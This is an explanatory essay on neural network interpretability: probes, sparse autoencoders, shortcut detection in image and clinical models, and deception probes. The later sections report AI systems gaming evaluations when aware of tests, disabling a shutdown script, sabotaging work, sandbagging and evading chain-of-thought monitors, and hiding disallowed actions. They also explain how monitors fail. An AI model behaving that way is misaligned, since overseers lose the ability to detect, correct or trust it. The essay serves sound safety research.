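# Why researchers study the interpretability of neural networks

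## What interpretability is and the three reasons given for it

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from instructions that a person wrote. Its makers can measure how often it is right, but they usually can't tell how it reaches its answers. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a working definition of interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms that a person can understand. This leaves open what should be explained, to whom, and how anyone would know that the explanation is right, and much of the field's disagreement is about these questions.

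Researchers commonly give three reasons for studying interpretability. It lets people check whether a model deserves trust and account for what it did. It helps engineers make models more efficient and robust. It also gives researchers and users words to describe how a model behaves. All three reasons start from the observation that a model's test scores do not show how it works.

### What is inside a network

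A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. With inputs 1 and 0.5 and weights 2 and −3, the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which the neuron passes on. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when somebody uses the network. The 0.5 is an activation, a number the network computes anew for each input.

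Training begins with random weights. A procedure measures the network's error on some examples, nudges every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No one decides what a given weight is for, so a trained network cannot be read like a program, where variables have names that other programmers can look up. Whoever runs the network can print out every number in it, but the printout doesn't explain what the numbers do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, reposted by SoylentNews, that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The newsletter essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares this to the steam engine, which people knew how to run long before they had the thermodynamics to explain it.

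The natural first guess is that each neuron stands for one thing, so that somewhere there is a cat neuron. Researchers looked, and mostly found neurons that respond to several things with no obvious connection, a phenomenon that Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* calls polysemanticity. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* has a toy version of the explanation that took hold. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, 2 and 3 bread. With three neurons this gains nothing, as there are only three pairs. But 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs, so a network that uses combinations has room for far more concepts than it has neurons. (Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire now disputes this picture, as *I Can See Everything* recounts.)

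A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "is French" or "is an insult". If a layer has 4,000 neurons, its activations for one input are 4,000 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Researchers can also move the point along the direction while the model is running, which they call steering. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one identifiable computation. For example, parts that register an open bracket might feed parts that make a closing bracket more likely later on.

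### Four basic tools

Attribution gives each input, or each internal part, a score for how much it contributed to an output. In a linear model, the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so input i contributed exactly wᵢxᵢ. A deep network is not linear, so attribution methods approximate these contributions. A common method multiplies xᵢ by the rate at which the output changes when input i changes slightly. The approximation can be poor where that rate changes quickly, because the effect of a tiny change is then a poor guide to the effect of a large one. For a picture, the scores form a map that highlights the influential pixels.

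A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. The simplest kind uses only an average. In an example from the same blog post, a researcher feeds texts about cats to a model with three neurons, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35), which is the cat direction. To test a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number and adds the results. A text with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores about 0.67 and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so the first is probably about cats. Better probes also learn from texts that aren't about cats and find the boundary that best separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

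Researchers use ablation to study that second question. They switch off an internal part, by setting its activations to zero or replacing them with their average over many inputs, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the part mattered for that output. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the part may have been idle or other parts may have compensated for its loss, an effect called self-repair.

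Researchers who use attribution to internal parts, probing or ablation have to choose what to look at. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to list the features the network itself uses. It is a second network that researchers train on the first network's activations, and it works in two steps. Let **a** be the activations of a layer for one input, and let **f** be a much longer list of numbers, one for each entry in a dictionary of possible features.

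Encode: **f** = ReLU(W_enc **a** + b_enc)

Decode: **â** = W_dec **f** + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder turns activations into feature strengths. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations as a sum of directions, where each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature and **f** holds how much of each to add. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make the following loss small:

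Loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the feature strengths and drives most of them to zero. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly by using thousands of features at once, but those features wouldn't help anyone understand the model. If λ were very large, every feature would be zero. Researchers also fix the length of each column of W_dec, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty just by shrinking **f** and lengthening the columns. They use the penalty on the assumption that any one input involves only a few of the concepts a model represents. A bread recipe, for example, probably doesn't involve cats, contract law or Norway. At the end, a person or another model reads the inputs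 on which a feature is strongest and guesses a name for it.

### Same scores, different workings

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs, 500 of which show a fox. All the fox photographs come from one camera, which prints a small yellow marker in the corner. Model A, which detects foxes, and Model B, which detects yellow markers, both score 100%.

The two models also score the same on every other measure computed from their predictions and the correct answers, because they give the same prediction on every test input. Distinguishing them requires an input on which they disagree. The test set has none, and ten thousand more photographs from the same sources would not supply one.

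If someone crops out the marker, Model A is still right on all 1,000 pictures. Model B outputs "no fox" every time, which is right only for the 500 pictures without a fox, so its accuracy falls to 50%. If someone instead puts the marker only on the pictures without a fox, Model B gets all 1,000 wrong. Researchers call the marker a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

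The four tools differ in what they can reveal here and in whether the researcher must already suspect the marker. An attribution map of Model B should highlight the corner of the picture, even if the researcher had never thought about markers. A probe for the marker might succeed on both models, because Model A may well represent the marker without using it. Training that probe also requires pictures where the marker and the fox don't always appear together, since otherwise the probe might be detecting the fox. Ablating the marker's direction would ruin Model B's performance and leave Model A's unchanged, which would show that only Model B depends on the marker, but a researcher would have to suspect the marker already to try this. A sparse autoencoder might list "yellow thing in corner" among its features without the researcher looking for it.

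Researchers who can crop out the marker don't need to look inside the network. Once they suspect a specific problem, running a new test usually takes less work than analyzing activations. The argument for looking inside is strongest when nobody knows which test to run.

### Where the reasons come from

The argument predates today's language models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that the usual scores are calculated from only predictions and correct answers, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something the scores don't measure. Lipton searched the literature and found that people used "interpretability" to refer to several different goals. Some wanted trust, and some wanted hints about cause and effect that scientists could then test. Others wanted models that still perform well in new conditions, more information for a human decision-maker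 than a prediction alone, or assurance that decisions were fair.

Lipton traces these aims to a mismatch between what training optimises and what people need once the model is in use. A hiring algorithm, for example, should account for ethics and the law as well as productivity, but nobody can simply express ethics and legality as a number to maximise. Lipton also cites work by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld from asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

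Lipton divided the methods, as well as the aims, into categories. Transparency means understanding a model's mechanism, for instance by working through the whole calculation or by giving each part a plain meaning. A post-hoc explanation gives useful information about a trained model without showing its mechanism, as when a diagnostic system points to similar past cases. Lipton doubted the then-common view that linear models are transparent and deep networks are not. He argued that a person can't work through a linear model with a vast number of inputs any more than a deep network, and that a compact network might be easier to work through than such a linear model.

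Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully write down the goal, a condition they called incompleteness. They separated this from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, because engineers can quantify uncertainty but not what the goal leaves out. For example, a safety engineer cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want a "fair" classifier without being able to define every bias it should avoid. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim saw no need for explanations where the goal is complete enough or the stakes are low, as in sorting mail by postal code. In their scheme, the most direct test of an explanation is whether real people do a real task better with it, such as finding more errors.

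By 2025, most of the attention had gone to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network through its internal parts and their interactions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and was written by nearly thirty researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, several of whom soon changed research direction. It has sections on how understanding a model might help people monitor, audit and control AI systems.

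### From full understanding to immediate use

Ambitious interpretability research aimed to reverse-engineer a whole network by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they produce its behaviour. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that this was no longer its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) said they would work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence and judge methods by their results on concrete tasks.

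Part of their reason was disappointment that reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach. They listed several obstacles: features spread across many neurons and layers, self-repair, and a reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders that showed no sign of going away. They also saw an opportunity, because models had begun to show behaviour worth explaining, such as deception. Most existing techniques worked poorly on this behaviour because it occurs in large models that reason at length and take many actions.

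The team offers its work on sparse autoencoders as a caution. They spent much of 2024 on the method and mostly measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but in hindsight nobody could say how useful a lower error was. They learned more from testing their prediction that a probe built on a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. For the most part, it did not. They still value sparse autoencoders for finding things that nobody was looking for, but when a researcher can already state the question, they think a purpose-built dataset works better, which is the same lesson as in the fox pictures example.

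Nanda and colleagues cite a success from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. This result was uninformative because the model had become good at recognising tests, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8% was measured with altered activations, and Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effect of removing evaluation awareness from side effects of the intervention.

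The team resolved another of its cases without needing to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took precedence. Once they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown did, the model always complied.

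Anthropic's own team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says that the team had historically aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms. It now concentrated on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's first reason was that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and someone needed to find out why. The second was that chains of thought were becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. This affects the DeepMind argument, because reading the model's reasoning settled the Gemini case and Lindsey expects that method to get worse. It is the baseline, the simpler method that a new one must beat to be worth using, and it may be weakening.

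A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the turn, asking what Newton or Darwin would have achieved had they considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps, which can also reduce risk a great deal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability takes more resources than its rivals, so if only the task score counts, the work that survives will be whatever raised the score, whether or not anybody understood more afterwards. The complaint seems fair for research meant to produce understanding, but it has less force where a company must decide next month whether to release a model.

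### The three reasons, and an objection to all of them

One reason to study interpretability is to judge whether a model can be trusted. Researchers want to check, before or during use, whether its good answers come from causes that people would accept, and to establish afterwards what caused a particular output. Interpretability succeeds at this if it finds faults that behavioural tests missed or identifies a cause that an experiment then confirms. Researchers call an explanation faithful only if it reports what actually caused the output, so one that merely sounds right does not count.

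The engineering reason is the easiest to test. If engineers know what the parts of a network do, they should be able to remove those that do nothing and repair those that depend on a cue that will soon disappear. The result is a smaller or more robust network, which anyone can compare with what ordinary methods produce for the same effort. Lipton's aims include robustness under new conditions but not smaller size, which came into the case for interpretability from other sources.

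The benefit of having words for a model's behaviour is harder to pin down. The claim is that terms such as "feature" and "circuit", and names for particular features and circuits, let researchers state findings that others can check and let users form correct expectations. This holds if two teams studying the same model mean the same thing by the same word, and if users who have learned the words predict the model's behaviour better than users who haven't.

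The objection is that interpretability is only a means to these ends and doesn't guarantee them. Discovering that Model B relies on yellow markers doesn't stop it from doing so; somebody still has to gather new pictures and retrain it. An explanation doesn't make a model trustworthy either. Lipton pointed out that if trust means confidence that a model performs well, high accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. If trust means feeling at ease, a person can feel at ease with a bad model. Interpretable models can also lack robustness. The American credit-scoring company FICO chose a simple statistical model partly because people can interpret it, but borrowers can still raise their scores by asking for bigger credit lines, which doesn't make them better able to repay. And interpretability isn't always necessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted that in parts of fairness and privacy research,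 researchers wrote down formal definitions and made rapid progress without it.

All of that is true, but it refutes only the strongest version of the claim. A blood test cures nobody, but doctors order it because the result changes what they do next. Doshi-Velez and Kim claimed only that interpretability helps people judge whether a system has the other properties they want, in cases where no formula can. Interpretability still has to be worth the effort compared with other ways of making that judgment. For the fox detector, the alternative is to test it on a few hundred photographs from a different camera.

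## Finding the shortcuts a model relies on

The fox detector is imaginary, but researchers have found a similar real classifier that recognised some horses by a tag in the corner of the photograph. They discovered this with a heatmap, an image that colours each pixel by its attribution score. If a model labels a photograph "horse" but the strongest colour is far from the horse, researchers should find out why. A heatmap's reliability depends on how its scores are calculated, and there are several ways to do this.

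### How the score gets back to the pixels

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) distributes an output score, such as the score for "horse", backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each unit receives a share of the score, called its relevance, and divides all of it among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. At the end, every pixel holds a share of the original score.

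Take a single unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and 1. The inputs contribute 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the output is 5, and the inputs receive a relevance of 3 and 2. The second input is the larger number, but it has the smaller weight and gets less of the credit. If the same unit sat in the middle of a network and had received a relevance of 10 from the layer above, it would pass down 6 and 4. In general, unit i receives

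Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) Rₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that unit k already has. The fraction is unit i's share of everything that flowed into unit k. These shares add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores add up to the output score. (The rule needs a small repair for cases where the contributions cancel out, because it would then divide by zero.)

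An explanation can be wrong even if its scores add up to the output. Suppose the second weight is −1. The contributions are now 3 and −2, and the output is 1. The rule gives the inputs scores of 3 and −2, which correctly marks the second as evidence against. Bach and colleagues point out that one could also divide the output in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. That gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4, which still add up to 1 but wrongly mark the second input as evidence in favor. So a heatmap depends partly on which rule its maker chose.

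### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used relevance propagation to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that uses statistics about small patches of an image. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both did well on horses. On certain horse pictures, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed because people rarely look through so many pictures one by one.

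To test the suspicion raised by the heatmap, the researchers edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the network's score barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

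Finding a shortcut with heatmaps still required someone to look at the right one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a procedure that computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, groups similar ones and checks how clearly the groups separate. A person then inspects a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For the horses, the procedure produced four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, a tag on an upright picture, and a tag on a wide picture. The tag probably formed two groups because the procedure compares where the relevance falls, and the tag's position depends on the picture's shape. A cue whose position varies between pictures would presumably be harder to find this way.

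The grouping also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, the model that had looked sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers padded the edges of the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of aeroplanes. The team had already checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. When they padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed a great deal. This is the best evidence in the paper, because nobody had planted the cue or suspected it.

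People still have to decide whether a shortcut they find is a fault. The same team examined a network that played a pinball video game better than humans do, and saw that its heatmaps had stopped highlighting the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch forever. A real pinball machine would have registered a tilt after a few hard shoves, but the strategy was excellent if the aim was only a high score in this game.

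### Chest X-rays

In 2020, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to see what they had learned. They made and audited hundreds of them, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. In the usual training data, the 408 COVID-19 images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, so a network could predict the diagnosis from any difference between the two sources, however trivial.

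The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, in Spain. An ordinary test thus revealed the problem, and heatmaps helped to explain it. DeGrave and colleagues made the heatmaps with an attribution method based on gradients, not relevance propagation. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, or the edges of the image.

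As with the horses, the researchers then edited the pictures. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the patient with it. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none changed the output as much.

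The networks used some real signs of the disease, along with easier signals in the data. DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image-generating network to redraw healthy X-rays as COVID-19 cases and the reverse. It clouded or cleared the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed side markers.

Their most important finding is that some shortcuts can also work at new hospitals, so testing a model there may not expose them. In both collections, sick and healthy patients were positioned differently, so a model could use positioning in Spain as well. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both places, which helps if one sex has more of the disease. Part of the performance that models kept on the new X-rays may therefore have relied on shortcuts too. The fox detector's owner would face the same problem if they tested it on a second camera that printed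 the same yellow marker.

A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### How a language model adds

A heatmap can highlight the corner of a photograph, but a map of a language model's input words doesn't show the model's intermediate steps, which are often the interesting part. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model that replaced its neurons with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened which others in producing the answer, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. Because these graphs describe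 the stand-in, the researchers checked them by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

Given 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

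The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. In the graph for this longer conversation, the researchers found the same features as before. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations people write, which is not how it learned to add.

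The two paths give the right answer for a good reason, so neither is a shortcut like the yellow marker. But asking the model is the easiest way to look for a shortcut, and here it produced a false account. An experiment supports the account drawn from the model's internals. The feature for 6 plus 9 also fires on some academic citations, such as one for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to work out that the volume appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

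Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a user who wants to understand one particular answer would probably not get a satisfying explanation. They also report that their published examples are the successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Race in clinical models

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied a higher-stakes cue, the patient's race. They gave hospital discharge summaries to two of Google's Gemma 2 language models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into about 16,000 features. For each summary, they recorded the highest value each feature reached, then trained a probe to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or white.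 This is harder than detecting explicit mentions of race, which appear in only 4.3% of the summaries.

The features' existing labels came from general text, and some made no sense in a hospital. For example, a feature labelled as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs fired on heart valve replacements. So Ahsan and Wallace first had another language model write new labels from the clinical text.

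In both models, the feature that best predicted race was one for African-American identity. In the smaller model, it also activated on preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients. More worryingly, it activated on incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use.

To test whether this feature affects what the models write, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it while the models read 500 short hospital records and judged whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race before answering, and when the first feature was strengthened, they usually wrote that the patient was Black. Yet none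 of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned race.

The 51- and 80-point figures show how far steering can shift the models' answers, not how much race matters in normal use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on a separate set of records. To measure the effect in normal use, they wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical records and compared the answers, which requires no access to the model's internals. The gap was statistically significant in all five combinations of task and model, but much smaller than under steering. It was largest when the larger model judged the risk of uterine fibroids, with the odds of a "yes" about 1.7 times as high for the Black version of the patient. On whether to give pain medication, where the right answer was always yes, the larger model was less likely to answer "yes"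 for Black patients, while the smaller one was more likely to.

Switching off race features reduced bias on an easy task but had little effect on harder ones. When the smaller model had to invent a patient who abuses cocaine, 88% of its patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off a single race feature reduced it to 46%. For tasks using real patient records and detailed pain scenarios, the researchers switched off every race feature they could identify, seven in one model and nine in the other, but the balance between "yes" and "no" moved by less than 3%. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, though in the cocaine task it overcorrected, making the model favor "yes" for white patients.

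Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic records race is spread across many features and mixed with medical ones. If so, anyone who wants to remove it has to decide whether each clinical feature is partly a proxy for race, and a tool that leaves that decision to people doesn't save them much work.

### When nobody suspects anything

Ahsan and Wallace knew they were looking for race, and DeGrave and colleagues knew from a failed test that something was wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked how much explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for or that anything is wrong.

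The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves so that they would know the right answer. In a set of hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. They trained other models on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background, and did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check whether a model relied on a shortcut, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often the model switched to the class associated with the shortcut. They treated a model as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

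They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps, using four methods that did not include relevance propagation. The second was concept activation, where the user names a concept, such as "hospital tag", and the method measures how much the model's answer depends on it. The third was a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a particular answer.

Heatmaps did reasonably well for a tester who already knew about the tag. On tagged hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps of the sound models, which didn't use the tag, also resembled that map, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61. Concept activation gave fewer false alarms. Neither approach worked reliably for the blur, even when the tester knew about it.

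For the case where nobody suspects the tag, Adebayo and colleagues assumed that the tester would see only images without it. They compared the heatmaps of sound and faulty models on those images and concluded that the maps gave no usable warning. The maps did differ on hand X-rays, where their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak on the paper's scale. But a tester with only one model has no sound version to compare it with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

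The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some of the participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
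|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Heatmaps helped somewhat, since people who saw one rated the faulty model 3 and people who saw no explanation rated it 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that is undecided about a model might well use it.

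*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a direct reply, and even its subtitle responds, stating that some explanations may be effective at finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this task, so that researchers can compare heatmaps and other methods on equal terms.

The aeroplane case is a stronger reply because heatmaps led researchers to the padding, which nobody had suspected. Whether heatmaps reveal an unsuspected shortcut depends on which pictures people can examine. A shortcut learned in training is present in the training pictures, so a team that has them can group their heatmaps and see the cue, as happened with the horses. A hospital that buys a finished model and tests it on its own X-rays, which lack the cue, is in the situation Adebayo and colleagues describe. The false alarms they report are a problem for both the team and the hospital,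 because a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model uses it. In the horse and X-ray cases, researchers proved that the model used the cue by cutting and pasting parts of the images.

Other cues, such as blur, have no particular location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a method that examines the data rather than the model. Its "detectives" are classifiers that each respond to one cue, such as sharpness. If a detective can tell the COVID-19 X-rays in a collection from the others, a model trained on that collection could use the same cue. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection compiled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, someone has to think of a cue before they can train a detective for it.

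A sparse autoencoder does not need such a list. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that covered gunshot wounds and incarceration without having asked about either, but they found it by asking about race. Someone without a question in mind would have had to read through 16,000 features, including one about heart valves that was labeled as car repairs.

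## Detecting deception from a model's activations

Ahsan and Wallace had 16,000 features to search because a sparse autoencoder extracts features without targeting a particular concept. People who only want to know whether a language model is deceiving them can instead train a probe to score how closely the model's activations resemble those it produces when it deceives someone.

Deception here means strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A model is deceptive in this sense if it fails a test on purpose, having reasoned that its developer will then release it, but not if it simply gets a date wrong.

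### Why reading the model's words may not be enough

The simplest way to look for deception is to read the chain of thought, or have a second model read it, for signs of a plan to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think this is sound for 2025 models, which struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing down the steps. The most sophisticated deception they knew of always involved written reasoning. They admit this evidence is biased, since researchers may have no way to notice deception that a model doesn't write down.

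Chains of thought aren't always faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of its own addition, although that wasn't deception. Newer models also write less that a monitor can use. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. OpenAI describes this as lower monitorability. Monitorability is how much evidence of misbehaviour the chain of thought contains, according to the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

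The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the drop in monitorability was significant at most output lengths. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* describes a test in which telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write a disproportionately short chain of thought. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The testers found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, so OpenAI suspects that the risk is largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

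Most of these results show what Astra can do when instructed, rather than what it does unprompted. On OpenAI's other tests, it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But a less readable model might also be flagged less often, because a monitor can only flag misbehaviour it detects.

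OpenAI says the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitors in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes that statement, thezvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose most of its value soon, but grants that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

Testers gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a partly finished task that already contained small acts of sabotage against research, and checked whether it continued the sabotage. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* reports that it did so in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In those cases, its outputs were also much more likely to contradict its written reasoning. This is a reason to distrust the final answer and to keep reading the chain of thought, which may reveal what the answer hides.

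### Building a probe

To train a deception probe, researchers first collect responses that they can label as honest or deceptive. For example, they might ask a model to answer the same questions truthfully and then as a liar would.

Next, they run the model on each response and record its activations at one layer. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token has its own list of activations, **h**. The choice of layer affects the result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise harmful requests and got the most reliable results from layer 20 of a Gemma 2 model with about 9 billion weights.

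The researchers then fit a score:

s = **w** · **h** + b

Here **w** is the probe's direction, like the cat direction earlier, and b shifts the total. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, whose average activations are (1, 2) on honest text and (3, 1) on deceptive text. The simplest choice for **w** is the difference between the averages, (2, −1). Setting b to −2.5 puts zero halfway between the two averages' scores, so the honest average scores −2.5 and the deceptive average scores 2.5. A new token with activations (3, 2) scores 6 − 2 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is on the deceptive side.

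Another common method, logistic regression, converts each score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). It then adjusts **w** and b to bring p as close as possible to 1 on the deceptive examples and 0 on the honest ones. Unlike the difference between averages, it accounts for how the examples spread around their averages.

The probe gives a score for every token, but a monitor needs one for the whole response. Averaging the token scores can hide a short lie. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, and the ten that form a lie each score 4 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.75, which looks honest. Taking the maximum gives 4 and catches the lie, but a long honest response is also more likely to contain one high score by chance. For harmful requests, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that taking the maximum generally worked best. Reading the activations at the marker that ends the user's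 turn worked about as well.

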